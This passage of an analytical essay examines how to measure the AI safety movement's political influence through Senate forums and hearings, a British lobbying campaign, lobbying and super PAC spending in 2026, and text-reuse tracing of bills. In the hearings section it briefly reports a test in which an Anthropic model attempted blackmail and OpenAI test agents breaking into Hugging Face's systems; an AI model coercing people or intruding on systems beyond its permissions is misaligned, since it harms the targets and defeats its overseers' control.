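Advocates also attended some of the other forums. Max Tegmark, president of the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, was at the forum on innovation. The wide definition adds Jack Clark of Anthropic at the first forum, Mackenzie Arnold of the Legal Priorities Project at the sixth and Anna Puglisi of the Georgetown center at the ninth.

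| Definition | "Doomsday" forum (17 guests) | All nine forums (165 places) |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow | 3 (18%) | 4 (2%) |
| Wide | 5 (29%) | 9 (5%) |

These counts are approximate. Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology attended the first forum, and counting his group's campaigning on AI as safety advocacy would add one to both totals in the last column. Musk signed the pause letter too, but he was also building his own AI company. Checking the funding of every think tank on the lists could raise the wide count further.

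But the choice of denominator matters more than any of these decisions. Someone could report 29% by using the wide definition for the eighth forum alone, and argue that the movement had captured the Senate, or report 2% by using the narrow definition for the whole series, and argue that senators ignored it. The overall share is low partly because advocates had little reason to attend a forum on copyright. The share at the eighth forum, which was about catastrophe, is more informative. At least four in five guests there were not advocates in the narrow sense, which suggests that the hosts wanted a range of views.

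Guest lists also don't show how much attention each person received. Several people at the fourth forum told Miller that the head of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, had spoken for a notable share of the time. Schumer began the eighth forum by giving each guest thirty seconds to estimate "p(doom)", the probability of catastrophe from AI, and "p(hope)". Russell said afterwards that a number of people had put p(doom) at zero, and that nearly all of them had a financial interest in AI. He was a little surprised that the senators had invited them.

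Fewer senators were attending by the eighth forum. Apart from the four hosts, only Tammy Baldwin and Alex Padilla, both Democrats, attended any of it, so the advocates spoke to at most six senators. The room was more crowded than usual, though, partly with congressional staff, who often draft bills.

After the last forum, Rounds said it was time for the committees to step in, and Schumer said work continued on drafting bipartisan legislation, according to Fortune (2023). In May 2024 the four hosts released a policy roadmap. Swipe Insight's *US Senate AI Group Releases Roadmap for AI Policy* (2024) highlights its coverage of democracy, privacy, intellectual property, innovation and military access to AI. The roadmap was not binding, and that Congress ended without passing a law to regulate frontier developers.

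When the hosts announced the second forum, they also introduced a bill that would offer rewards for finding flaws in AI systems and order several reports. The bill came before the discussion of doomsday in December, so it cannot have been a response to it.

### Six Senate hearings on AI oversight

Researchers can use public hearings to study what witnesses said as well as who they were. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) examined six hearings on AI oversight held by a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in 2023 and 2024, with 15 hours of testimony and 21 witnesses. She grouped passages of one to six lines by theme and found three beliefs that industry witnesses often expressed and senators repeated: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that its development is inevitable, and that American companies' success serves the nation's values and interests.

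Leach concludes that the witnesses "overwhelmingly" represented the technology industry. In her text she counts ten of sixteen witnesses as industry, but her appendix lists 21. There she lists eight (38%) as industry alone. Adding the three listed as partly industry brings the share to 52%, and adding the two listed as formerly industry brings it to 62%. Industry was well represented on any of these counts, but in the appendix it has a majority only if the partly industry witnesses are included.

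Some of those borderline witnesses are AI safety advocates. Leach places Bengio partly in industry, although he attended the hearing as an academic calling for regulation. The two listed as formerly in industry are William Saunders, a former OpenAI employee who had become a critic of the company, and Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who had voted to remove Altman. Under the narrow definition, only Bengio and Russell are clear advocates, making up 10% of the witnesses. The wide definition could add Toner, Saunders and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, which would raise the share to 24%. One study could count all of these except Russell towards industry's share, and another could count the same four people towards the safety movement's.

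The hearing where Bengio and Russell testified shows that access does not guarantee agreement. The subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, mentioned that some experts had asked for a pause in AI development and said, "I don't think it's going to happen." Leach attributes this to the belief that AI is inevitable, which she thinks industry helped to spread.

Her evidence shows that senators and companies shared this belief, but it is weaker evidence of who persuaded whom. Senator Cory Booker and an executive of the chipmaker Nvidia both compared AI to a genie that could not be put back in the bottle, but Booker did so at the first hearing and the executive at the third. A stronger test would compare what senators said before, during and after they heard from industry, and would account for news coverage that both senators and executives read.

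### Hearings on catastrophic risk in 2025 and 2026

Counting hearings with "risk" or "safety" in the title can miss hearings where members discussed AI risk. In June 2025, for example, a House committee held a hearing called "Authoritarians and Algorithms: Why U.S. AI Must Lead". According to the blogger thezvi, in *Congress Asks Better Questions*, most of the discussion was about beating China, but members also asked about machines escaping human control and about a test in which Anthropic's model had attempted blackmail. One witness, Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, an advocacy group, said that alongside the contest with China there was a race towards superintelligence, in which any country might lose control.

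Jack Clark also testified, and a congresswoman questioned him about Anthropic's links to Open Philanthropy and the Biden administration. Her question shows that lawmakers can also use an invitation to make a witness answer for his associates in public.

On March 3, 2026, a Senate Commerce subcommittee held a hearing called "Less Hype, More Help". The Senate Commerce Committee's *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* lists four witnesses, three from companies that make or use AI and one from the Brookings Institution, a think tank. None was a safety advocate under the narrow definition. Legis1's *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* describes the hearing as a deliberate move away from doomsday scenarios.

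That is a reasonable reading of the title and the witness list, but the committee did not state that aim. Ted Budd, the subcommittee's chair, acknowledged worries about jobs, children and communities in his opening remarks, and also called innovation "the lifeblood of the American economy" (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Senator Budd Chairs Subcommittee Hearing to Evaluate Innovative Deployment of AI*, 2026). The witnesses seem to have been there to support a view he already held.

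Three months later, a House subcommittee held a hearing on frontier models as a cybersecurity problem. The witnesses included a Google executive, the head of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, and the head of a security start-up (Hendrix, 2026, *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*). Congress can therefore discuss the dangers of advanced AI without calling safety advocates as witnesses.

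In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In September, staff at Anthropic warned that AI could end humanity, and *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) described the alarm that followed. Senator Bernie Sanders arranged a private bipartisan briefing for September 16 with Geoffrey Hinton, Tegmark and Ajeya Cotra, who had investigated the Hugging Face attack (Stan, 2026, *Bernie Sanders convenes a private Senate briefing on AI dangers*). Tegmark said afterwards that concern about AI was finally breaking through in Washington (Cirrone, 2026, *MIT professor says AI risks are uniting Bernie Sanders, Steve Bannon*), but his view is weak evidence because he was judging the effect of his own side's campaign.

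Two weeks later, a Senate Homeland Security subcommittee held a hearing on "Rogue AI". *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) names five witnesses. Three led nonprofit or research groups concerned with dangerous AI: Chris Painter of METR and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which both test AI systems, and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI's development. The other two were a law professor and an executive from an industrial cybersecurity company.

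Under the wide definition, advocates made up 60% of these witnesses, about twice their share at the "doomsday" forum. A strict coder might count only Kokotajlo, since METR and Apollo are mainly research organisations, although Hobbhahn recommended independent testing of models throughout their development. The industry's share was lower than the chair intended because Altman declined his invitation, and witness lists omit people who decline.

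The Hugging Face attack probably explains these invitations better than lobbying does. Painter could tell the senators that OpenAI had launched about 10,000 agents and that roughly 700 of them had taken part in the break-in. Few people outside the companies could have supplied such details. The advocates had spent years building the expertise that made them useful in a crisis. That may be a form of influence, but counting testimony does not distinguish it from the effect of the crisis.

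The chair, Josh Hawley, may also have wanted support for a view he already held. He argued at the hearing that developers should pay for the damage their systems cause, and in 2023 he had sponsored a bill with Blumenthal to deny AI companies immunity under Section 230, which protects websites from liability for what their users post. The witnesses did not give him the idea that AI companies should be liable, though they may have strengthened his case.

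In his five-minute opening statement, published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) put the chance of companies automating AI research by the end of 2028 at about 50%. The testimony did not settle the matter for Senators Gary Peters, a Democrat, and Joni Ernst, a Republican, who both worried that slowing down would help China. If Kokotajlo influenced the subcommittee, the evidence should appear later, in bills or votes that differ from what its members already supported.

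### ControlAI's campaign in Britain

ControlAI, a campaign group that wants to prevent the development of superintelligence, began contacting British parliamentarians in December 2024. Its staff brief politicians one at a time and ask them to sign a statement that mentions the risk of extinction and calls for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. By May 5, 2026, 125 had signed, including 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. About three full-time staff worked on the campaign and held more than 160 meetings.

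These figures come from an assessment on the Effective Altruism Forum by lgonza and a co-author, who have a clear conflict of interest. They belong to Torchbearer Community, which works with ControlAI and which some of ControlAI's staff helped to found. ControlAI supplied much of their data and had the chance to comment on a draft. They disclosed all this and invited criticism. Their assessment recommended that donors give ControlAI more money.

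The assessment estimates that about 48.5% of politicians who had not already supported the campaign signed after a meeting. Dividing the 125 signatures by the 160 meetings would give 78%, but some people signed without a meeting. If all 160 meetings had been with different, uncommitted politicians, a 48.5% rate would have produced only about 78 signatures. The assessment attributes another five to ten to emails from ControlAI's subscribers, which still leaves many signatures unexplained.

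A high conversion rate does not necessarily mean the briefings changed minds. Politicians who agree to discuss extinction with a campaign group are probably more sympathetic than those who ignore its emails. Signatories of the statement also ask Britain to deliver "its promise to introduce binding regulation", so a Labour MP could sign without opposing the party's declared policy. A better test would be to offer briefings to a random half of the willing politicians first and compare how many in each half signed.

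lgonza and the co-author compared ControlAI with eight other campaigns and concluded that it was among the fastest. Two of the eight did not count national politicians at all: one collected pledges from local councillors and the other from voters. Three more counted membership of parliamentary groups or signatures on open letters over periods of three to 40 years. The other three sought support for a specific measure, and their monthly rates can be worked out from the assessment's figures:

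| Campaign | Supporters | Months | Supporters per month | MPs per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI | 125 MPs, peers and devolved legislators | 16 | 7.8 | about 2.9 |
| Zero Hour, for a climate and nature bill | 192 MPs and 54 peers | 66 | 3.7 | 2.9 |
| People's Pledge, for a referendum on the EU | 87 MPs | 12 | 7.3 | 7.3 |
| The Big Ask, for a climate change law | 412 MPs | 42 | 9.8 | 9.8 |

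ControlAI recruited supporters twice as fast as Zero Hour overall, but at the same rate among MPs. That is impressive for three people working on an unfamiliar issue. The Big Ask had a staff of at least 120 and asked MPs only to sign a motion, which is a small commitment. Zero Hour's average covers more than five years, and by then a campaign has usually approached its most likely supporters. But the claim that ControlAI was exceptionally fast depends partly on counting peers and devolved legislators.

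The assessment also says that the campaign reached 8.9% of all parliamentarians. That implies a total of about 1,400, roughly the size of the two Houses at Westminster, but a quarter of the signatories sit elsewhere. The Westminster signatories alone would be about 6.6% of that total.

### Ministers' meetings with the AI industry

The same assessment used government disclosures to count ministers' meetings about AI from the last quarter of 2024 to the last quarter of 2025. AI companies and their allies had at least 530, and ControlAI had about one. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which leads on AI policy, accounted for 314 of the industry's meetings and none of ControlAI's. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind had 37 meetings there, compared with 28 for all non-industry groups combined.

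The industry figure covers more than 50 organisations, an average of at most about ten meetings each, while the other figure covers a single campaign group, so the two do not show that industry had 530 times as much access as the safety movement. Other safety advocates may have met ministers too. Ministers also meet technology companies about investment, public contracts and data centres, and some of those meetings may have nothing to do with safety rules.

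ControlAI's 160 meetings cannot be compared with the industry's 530. ControlAI mostly met backbench MPs and peers, who do not have to disclose such meetings, so the only record is ControlAI's own. The industry's figure comes from official disclosures of ministers' meetings, and nobody knows how many backbenchers the companies met. lgonza and the co-author acknowledge that the comparison is not like for like.

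Whom each side met still matters, because the British government controls most of Parliament's timetable and few bills pass without its support. ControlAI's signatories can ask questions, hold debates and propose amendments to bills, as some did in March 2026 with one on emergency shutdown powers. But a minister can decide whether the promised AI regulation is introduced, and in the disclosed meetings ministers heard about AI mostly from the companies the regulation would cover.

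## Lobbying and campaign spending

Spending is the easiest sign of political effort to find in the United States, because lobbying disclosures report it and federal law also makes political committees report what they spend on elections. Journalists often treat it as a measure of power. American lobbying disclosures don't name the officials who were lobbied, whereas British disclosures list the companies a minister met but not what those companies spent on lobbying.

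### What lobbyists have to disclose

Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, companies, nonprofits and lobbying firms file an LD-2 report every quarter. The filer names its lobbyists, gives one total for its lobbying income or spending, chooses issue codes from a fixed list and describes the issues in its own words. It does not have to say which side it took.

Small lobbying efforts do not appear in disclosure records. An organisation with its own lobbyists has to register only if it spends more than $16,000 a quarter on lobbying, and a lobbying firm has to register for a client only if that client pays it more than $3,500 a quarter. People count as lobbyists only if lobbying takes up at least a fifth of their work for that client or employer. PauseAI volunteers and chief executives who occasionally visit senators usually fall below this threshold.

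cainhillier, in *Feeling the Elephant*, tried to map AI lobbying from these reports, with mixed results. In one of them, a lobbying firm reported that Microsoft had paid it $60,000 in the last quarter of 2024. A single description covered AI, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy and government surveillance, and further entries covered antitrust and patents. Nobody outside can tell how much of the $60,000 went on AI. Searching the reports for keywords is also unreliable. "Safety" finds lobbying on child protection as well as on dangerous AI, and most early reports that mentioned federal preemption (national law overriding state law) concerned banks and other financial institutions.

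Safety groups' filings can be just as vague. In a recent engagement, Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI regulation, listed science and technology, the computer industry and consumer protection as its issues but named no bill, according to Legis1. Federal reports also leave out lobbying in the states, where the frontier AI laws have passed. The Washington Examiner's *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* reports that Encode and another safety group, the Secure AI Project, hired lobbyists in Nebraska within days of each other.

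### Federal lobbying totals

Anthropic spent $3.53 million on federal lobbying in the first half of 2026, OpenAI $2.22 million, Google about $6.5 million and Microsoft about $5 million, according to Financial Times figures in digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet*. Gold (2026) reported in *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* that Meta spent $5.9 million in the third quarter alone.

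Safety groups spend far less on lobbying. Longterm Wiki's *Center for AI Safety Action Fund* puts that group's federal lobbying spending in 2025 at about $420,000, including $110,000 paid to an outside firm. The figure is uncertain because the wiki's automated check could not confirm it. If it is roughly right, Anthropic was spending on lobbying in 2026 at about seventeen times the 2025 rate of one of the best-known safety organisations.

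The company totals include lobbying on issues other than AI. Meta and Google also lobbied on children's online safety and copyright, and Microsoft on tax and software patents, according to Axios' *Anthropic outspends OpenAI in biggest-ever lobbying quarter* (2026). Almost everything Anthropic lobbies on concerns AI. Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026) lists AI safety standards, export controls and cybersecurity among the company's topics. It is unclear whether Anthropic should count as a safety advocate, but if it does, it accounts for most of the safety movement's known federal lobbying.

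Lobbying and campaign spending measures a group's effort, which often rises when the group is in trouble. POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* links a jump in the third quarter of 2026 to bipartisan criticism of the industry and the prospect of regulation. *OpenAI and Anthropic now out-lobby Nvidia in Washington* (Stan, 2026) reports that Anthropic outspent Nvidia, the world's most valuable company, in the second quarter, but few people would conclude that Anthropic had more influence in Washington. By September, President Trump's allies were publicly attacking Anthropic.

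### Super PACs and their donors

A super PAC is a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums for or against candidates as long as it does not coordinate with them. The 2026 midterms were the first general election in which super PACs focused on AI spent heavily. Gage puts their spending at $72.3 million by November 6. Of this, the side that favours regulation spent $44.4 million, about 60% more than the industry side's $27.9 million.

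The industry's money came mainly through Leading the Future. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The group wants light regulation and a single national law that overrides state laws. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that it had raised more than $140 million by October. It finished with just over $20 million, and advertising for and against candidates explains only a small part of the difference. Some of the $140 million may have been pledges, since Brockman withdrew a planned second $25 million. Leading the Future also funds Build American AI, a nonprofit whose advocacy isn't counted as spending on candidates.

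The largest network on the other side is Public First, which backs Democrats through one super PAC and Republicans through another. Its money is only partly Anthropic's, though people often describe it that way. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave $1 million. The company made a much larger gift to the network's nonprofit arm but barred it from spending that money on elections. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who’s funding them* calculated that at least $5.5 million of the money the nonprofit had passed to super PACs must therefore have come from other, unnamed donors. However, a restricted gift can still free up money for campaigns by paying for a group's other work.

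Two smaller groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, belong to Gage's "AI Populists" and mostly attack candidates friendly to the industry. Teachers' unions help fund Guardrails Alliance, and a veteran of Kamala Harris's presidential campaign helps lead Tomorrow Together.

### One label for several movements

The $72.3 million comes from a tracker run by Transformer, a publication about AI politics. Transformer's *About This Tracker* explains that its editors choose which committees to follow and group those that share funders. The tracker labels each side "pro-innovation" or "pro-safety". The "pro-safety" label covers researchers who fear extinction, unions worried about jobs, and an AI company that might gain from rules its rivals dislike. The $44.4 million is therefore an upper limit on what AI safety advocates spent through these committees, and the true figure could be much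 lower.

Other counts divide the money differently. Rouhandeh's *These are the candidates attracting the most AI money in the midterms* (2026) sorts groups into AI "boosters" and "skeptics". Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) treats Anthropic and OpenAI as parts of one industry trying to buy influence. Sataua's *Here's how the candidates backed by AI super PACs fared* (2026) uses a total from Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the writer Molly White.

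| Source | What it counts | Total |
|---|---|---|
| Gage | AI super PACs' spending on candidates, both sides, to November 6 | $72.3 million |
| Sataua | AI super PACs' spending across 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Rouhandeh | Direct spending by pro-AI groups only, late October | over $29 million |
| Curi | Safety groups and individual donors, mid-October | $48 million |
| Campaign Legal Center | Gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and nonprofits | over $180 million |

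How political spending is classified can change which side is counted as losing a race. Public First spent $960,000 to help Rhett Marques, an Alabama Republican, win his primary, and he lost in November. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, lists this among the industry's defeats. Transformer's tracker classifies the same money as "pro-safety", which makes the loss a defeat for the industry's opponents.

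Curi's $48 million is higher than Gage's $44.4 million, although Curi published three weeks earlier. Gage's tally of super PAC spending leaves out the individual donations that Curi counted. Curi's total may also include money that groups had raised but not spent. Guardrails Alliance, for example, had raised $11.7 million but announced only $1.2 million of advertising in early October.

Gage's figures are also provisional, because committees' post-election reports were not due until December 3. Corrections to the spending totals should be small, since committees must report late spending on candidates within a day. The reports matter more for identifying donors, because the previous filings covered only the period through mid-October.

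### Results in November

Sledge found that the two main networks had spent $50.7 million on the primaries, including $21.3 million on a single candidate in New York. By late October, only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races.

In the general election, party explains nearly all the results that Gage lists for the two networks, leaving aside Leading the Future's wins in safe seats:

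| Network | Democrats it backed | Republicans it backed |
|---|---|---|
| Public First | 4 won | 1 won, 4 lost |
| Leading the Future | 1 won | 3 lost |

All five Democrats won and seven of the eight Republicans lost, whichever network supported them. In Florida's 25th District, the industry's network backed the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, who won by five points against a Republican backed by Public First. The Democrats' record slightly overstates their strength, since one of the five, Scott Wiener, who wrote California's frontier AI bills, ran in heavily Democratic San Francisco.

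### Why "11 for 11" proves little

Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together had 11 targets between them, and all of them lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Republican senator from Ohio, so the 11 targets were ten people. Nine of the ten were Republicans, in a year when Democrats flipped more than 40 House seats, so the losses may not reflect the groups' influence.

Suppose each of those nine Republicans had an 80% chance of losing before any advertisement ran. If the races were independent, all nine would lose about 13% of the time (0.8⁹ ≈ 0.13). But a national swing affects every race at once. If it raised each candidate's chance of losing to 95%, all nine would lose about 63% of the time even if no one spent money against them. The groups also chose some of their targets late. Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election advertising on October 7, when polls could already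 show which Republicans were weak.

Seven of the targets were Republicans running for the House, and one of them, Laurie Buckhout, was challenging a sitting Democrat. The two groups could therefore have helped flip at most six seats, while Democrats flipped more than 30 others without their spending.

Jimmy Gomez, a California Democrat whom Leading the Future had backed, is the most interesting case of the ten. He lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist, so a swing from Republicans to Democrats cannot explain his defeat. The race was too close to call the next day, so even a small effect could have decided it. But voters had many other reasons to choose Gonzales-Torres, and one race is not enough to show which of them mattered.

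### Comparing results with forecasts

White's *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (2026) suggests a better method, which is to sort races by how competitive they were. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC network, boasted that it had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races. White found that it had won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future's early record was similarly inflated by easy wins. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* notes that the group's Republican arm spent more than $1.2 million on two Texas candidates who won their primaries outright, in races that were never close.

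A researcher could go further and use margins. For each candidate a group targeted, the shortfall is the margin forecast before the spending began minus the actual margin. Then:

effect of spending ≈ average shortfall of targeted candidates − average shortfall of similar candidates nobody targeted

If targeted Republicans did six points worse than forecast and similar Republicans elsewhere did five points worse, the spending may have lowered the targets' results by one point. Subtracting the second figure from the first removes the national swing, which hurt both groups. The forecast must predate the advertising, because later polls may already include its effect.

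Ten candidates are too few to detect an effect that small. If shortfalls typically vary by about six points from race to race, an average over ten races has a standard error of nearly two points (6/√10 ≈ 1.9). The spending would have to move the margin by about four points for a researcher to be fairly confident that it had any effect.

Similar races without the spending are also hard to find. *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026) cites an analysis by the news site Semafor that found Democrats airing advertisements against technology companies or data centres in more than 130 races. Many untargeted Republicans therefore faced much the same message from their opponents. In Ohio, crypto groups spent more than $64 million to help Husted, so his race would be a poor test of the effect of advertising about AI.

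Even if advertisements measurably changed votes, that would not show that voters had judged a candidate's AI policy, because the advertisements may be about something else. Koltai (2026), in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*, examined more than 300 online video campaigns, and some of the messages were not about AI. An advertisement from Leading the Future's Democratic arm praised a Utah candidate for having fought back against MAGA, Trump's movement, while another AI-funded one called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior".

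### How each side read the results

*AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that Public First called the midterms "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". The industry's super PACs spent more on Darline Graham, a Republican, than on any other candidate in a competitive general-election race, and she lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline". But most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, which is a problem for a group that wants both parties to support regulation.

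Leading the Future answered that it was committed to several election cycles and that "2028 will show who actually cares". It had earlier argued that a federal AI law would need 60 Senate votes, and therefore support from both parties, which is a fair reason to fund safe incumbents. Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Voters turned against parts of the industry. In an NBC exit poll, 56% called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote, and 40 of 41 local ballot measures went against data centres. This opposition may have hurt candidates linked to AI money, but it is weak evidence of support for the safety movement's main cause. Campaign Legal Center notes that people who opposed a data centre near their home told Gallup they worried mostly about the environment and their quality of life.

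In a Democratic primary for Congress, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and the safety group Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety and who, Fortune (2026) reported, promised to take no cues from either company. The safety groups may have lost very little on policy, but they may also have spent $15 million on a contest between two candidates who agreed with them.

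Brad Carson of Public First called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". Nathan Calvin of Encode AI argued that politicians feared Leading the Future when it entered the race but did not fear it much afterwards. If so, the money worked by reassuring legislators who were watching, an effect that election results would not show. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) offers another explanation, that the attacks mainly made Bores better known. Researchers could test Calvin's claim by checking whether members of Congress who had avoided AI bills before the primary started sponsoring them afterwards, and by asking their staff why.

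## Bill text traced to advocates

A bill's wording is closer to a government decision than a meeting or a donation is. If a clause from an advocacy group's draft appears in a statute, the group may well have had some effect, and anyone can compare the two documents. Researchers call such shared wording text reuse. The programs that detect it use methods from plagiarism checking and genetics. They are good at finding copied passages, but it is much harder to show that the copying changed what a legislature did.

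### How programs find shared wording

Wilkerson, Smith and Stramp (2014), in *Tracing the Flow of Policy Ideas in Legislatures*, wanted to know where the parts of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 American health insurance law, had come from. They compared it with every version of every bill in the same Congress, 28,891 texts in all:

1. They removed titles and tables of contents and cut the bills into sections. This left 119,704 different sections and 7.2 billion possible pairs.
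2. They split each section into overlapping sequences of ten words.
3. They kept only pairs of sections that shared at least five of these sequences, and ignored very common ones. About 1.6 million pairs remained.
4. They found the best-matching passages in each pair and scored them.
5. They discarded boilerplate, the standard language that many bills contain, such as clauses ordering a report.

The scoring step uses the Smith-Waterman algorithm, which biologists use to compare genetic sequences. For every position *i* in one passage and *j* in the other, it calculates the score of the best match that ends there:

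H(*i*, *j*) = max[0, H(*i*−1, *j*−1) + W(*i*, *j*), E(*i*, *j*), F(*i*, *j*)]

W is +2 if the two characters are the same and −1 if they differ. E and F are the best scores for matches ending in a gap, meaning text that only one passage contains. A gap lowers the score by 5 points, plus 0.5 for each character in it. The score cannot fall below zero, so a match can begin anywhere. The program can therefore find one copied paragraph in two sections that otherwise have nothing in common.

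Here are two invented clauses, scored with the same weights but by whole words to keep the example short:

- Clause A: "A large developer shall write and publish a safety plan before releasing any frontier model."
- Clause B: "Each company shall write and publish a detailed safety plan before deploying any frontier model."

| Clause A | Clause B | Points | Running score |
|---|---|---|---|
| shall write and publish a | shall write and publish a | +10 | 10 |
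| (gap) | detailed | −5.5 | 4.5 |
| safety plan before | safety plan before | +6 | 10.5 |
| releasing | deploying | −1 | 9.5 |
| any frontier model | any frontier model | +6 | 15.5 |

The match starts at "shall" because including the different words before it would lower the score. If clause B had "may" instead of "shall", the match would start one word later and score 13.5. Publishing a plan would then be optional, but the score would drop by only two points. A clause that imposed the same duty in completely different words would score close to zero.

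### How often the programs are wrong

To test their method, Wilkerson and colleagues had people read 3,400 of the matches involving the health law and judge whether the two passages shared a policy idea. Only about 16% did, and boilerplate was the largest category. After filtering out boilerplate, the program found 97.3% of the shared ideas, but only 65% of the matches it flagged contained one. Most of the wrong matches were boilerplate that the filter had missed, so the researchers labelled another 2,000 matches to improve it.

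A match required at least 1,046 points. At two points per character, a passage needs at least 523 matching characters, or roughly 90 words. That threshold suits a long health bill, but it would miss a one-line definition of which models an AI bill covers, which may be the bill's most important provision.

Of the health law's 432 substantive sections, 312 matched sections of 204 earlier bills. Republicans had sponsored about a quarter of those bills, although every Republican in Congress opposed the law. The best-supported case is a clause giving employees breaks to express breast milk, which matched bills by Senator Jeff Merkley and Representative Carolyn Maloney. Maloney's website said the provision came from their bill. Such confirmation matters because, as Wilkerson and colleagues acknowledge, text reuse alone cannot establish causes.

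Programs are much worse at finding bills that pursue similar policies in different words. In *Text as Policy*, Linder, Desmarais and colleagues (2018) applied the same algorithm to about 500,000 state bills and tested whether high scores could identify bills that the National Conference of State Legislatures had listed together as covering the same subject. A high score was a reliable sign that two bills were listed together, but most pairs listed together did not have high scores. A lack of shared text is therefore weak evidence that two bills are unrelated.

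Linder and colleagues also handled boilerplate differently. Instead of discarding it, they reduced a match's score according to how much its vocabulary resembled that of 1,000 randomly chosen matches:

adjusted score = raw score × (1 − average similarity to other matches)

Lowering the scores of language that is common among the matches means researchers don't have to decide whether each passage is boilerplate. But if dozens of states copied the same AI clause, its language would also become common, and the adjustment could lower the score of the copying that researchers wanted to find.

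### Model bills

A model bill is a template that an organisation writes for legislators to introduce. Researchers who have the template can search bills for copies of its text. In *Capturing Business Power Across the States with Text Reuse*, Hertel-Fernandez and Kashin compiled nearly 1,000 leaked proposals from a leading business lobbying group to study how business influences state policy.

USA Today and the Arizona Republic later searched nearly a million bills and found at least 10,000 that were almost entirely copies of model legislation. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *About this report*, their program reduced words to their roots, looked for shared strings of six words and gave each bill up to 100 points based on the length and number of its matches. The reporters counted only bills that scored at least 80. They estimated that legislators had probably copied another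 10,000 bills that scored lower, so the threshold roughly halved the total. The program also could not flag a bill whose sponsor had copied the idea but not the wording.

### Whose wording appears in AI bills

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at Brown University and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), is the largest study of this kind on AI. The researchers collected 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 from the states and 240 from Congress. They compared sentences of at least ten words and called a bill "highly similar" to a model bill if at least ten of the model bill's sentences had a match of 80% or better.

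The researchers tested three model bills. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law. Workday, which sells human resources software, reportedly wrote another. The third came from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), which brings together conservative state legislators and businesses.

| Model bill | 2023 | 2024 | Early 2025 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lawyers' Committee | 4 | 3 | 5 | 12 |
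| Workday | 3 | 5 | 1 | 9 |
| ALEC | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |

At most 25 of the 1,804 bills, or 1.4%, were highly similar to any of the three templates. The share of AI bills written by outside groups could be higher, because Pham and colleagues could search only for templates they had. They also shortened the 245 longest bills to the parts around AI keywords, keeping about 23% of the text on average, which could have removed copied sentences. The similarity threshold also excluded a Connecticut bill that journalists had linked to Workday's model bill.

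None of the three templates came from an AI safety group, so the study gives almost no information about the safety movement's influence. It does show that civil rights groups and companies that sell software to employers also supplied text. A search using SB 1047 as the template would be more relevant, but it would need newer bills, since the sample ends before California and New York passed their frontier AI laws.

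The method is most useful for comparing two documents. The AI Civil Rights Act, which Senator Edward Markey introduced in 2024, followed the Lawyers' Committee's model bill almost sentence by sentence but left out the model's section on data security. *Making Sense of AI Policy Using Computational Tools* (2026), by the same researchers, confirms that the bill was explicitly based on the model. The comparison therefore shows what the group supplied and what it failed to get into the draft. The ACLU had endorsed the bill, so the researchers were not neutral, but anyone can repeat the comparison.

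### SB 1047

In California, a bill's "sponsor" is an outside group that proposes it or helps write it, and its "author" is the legislator who introduces it. Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode and Economic Security California Action, which campaigns against concentrated economic power.

The bill applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and Wiener later added a minimum training cost of $100 million. Developers would have had to write safety protocols, be able to shut their models down and protect whistleblowers. The bill also proposed a new state regulator called the Frontier Model Division and a public computing cluster called CalCompute. Public records list the bill's sponsors but not who wrote each clause. The shutdown and testing duties fit the Center for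 AI Safety's concerns, and CalCompute fits those of Economic Security California Action, but linking these provisions to the groups is an inference from their aims.

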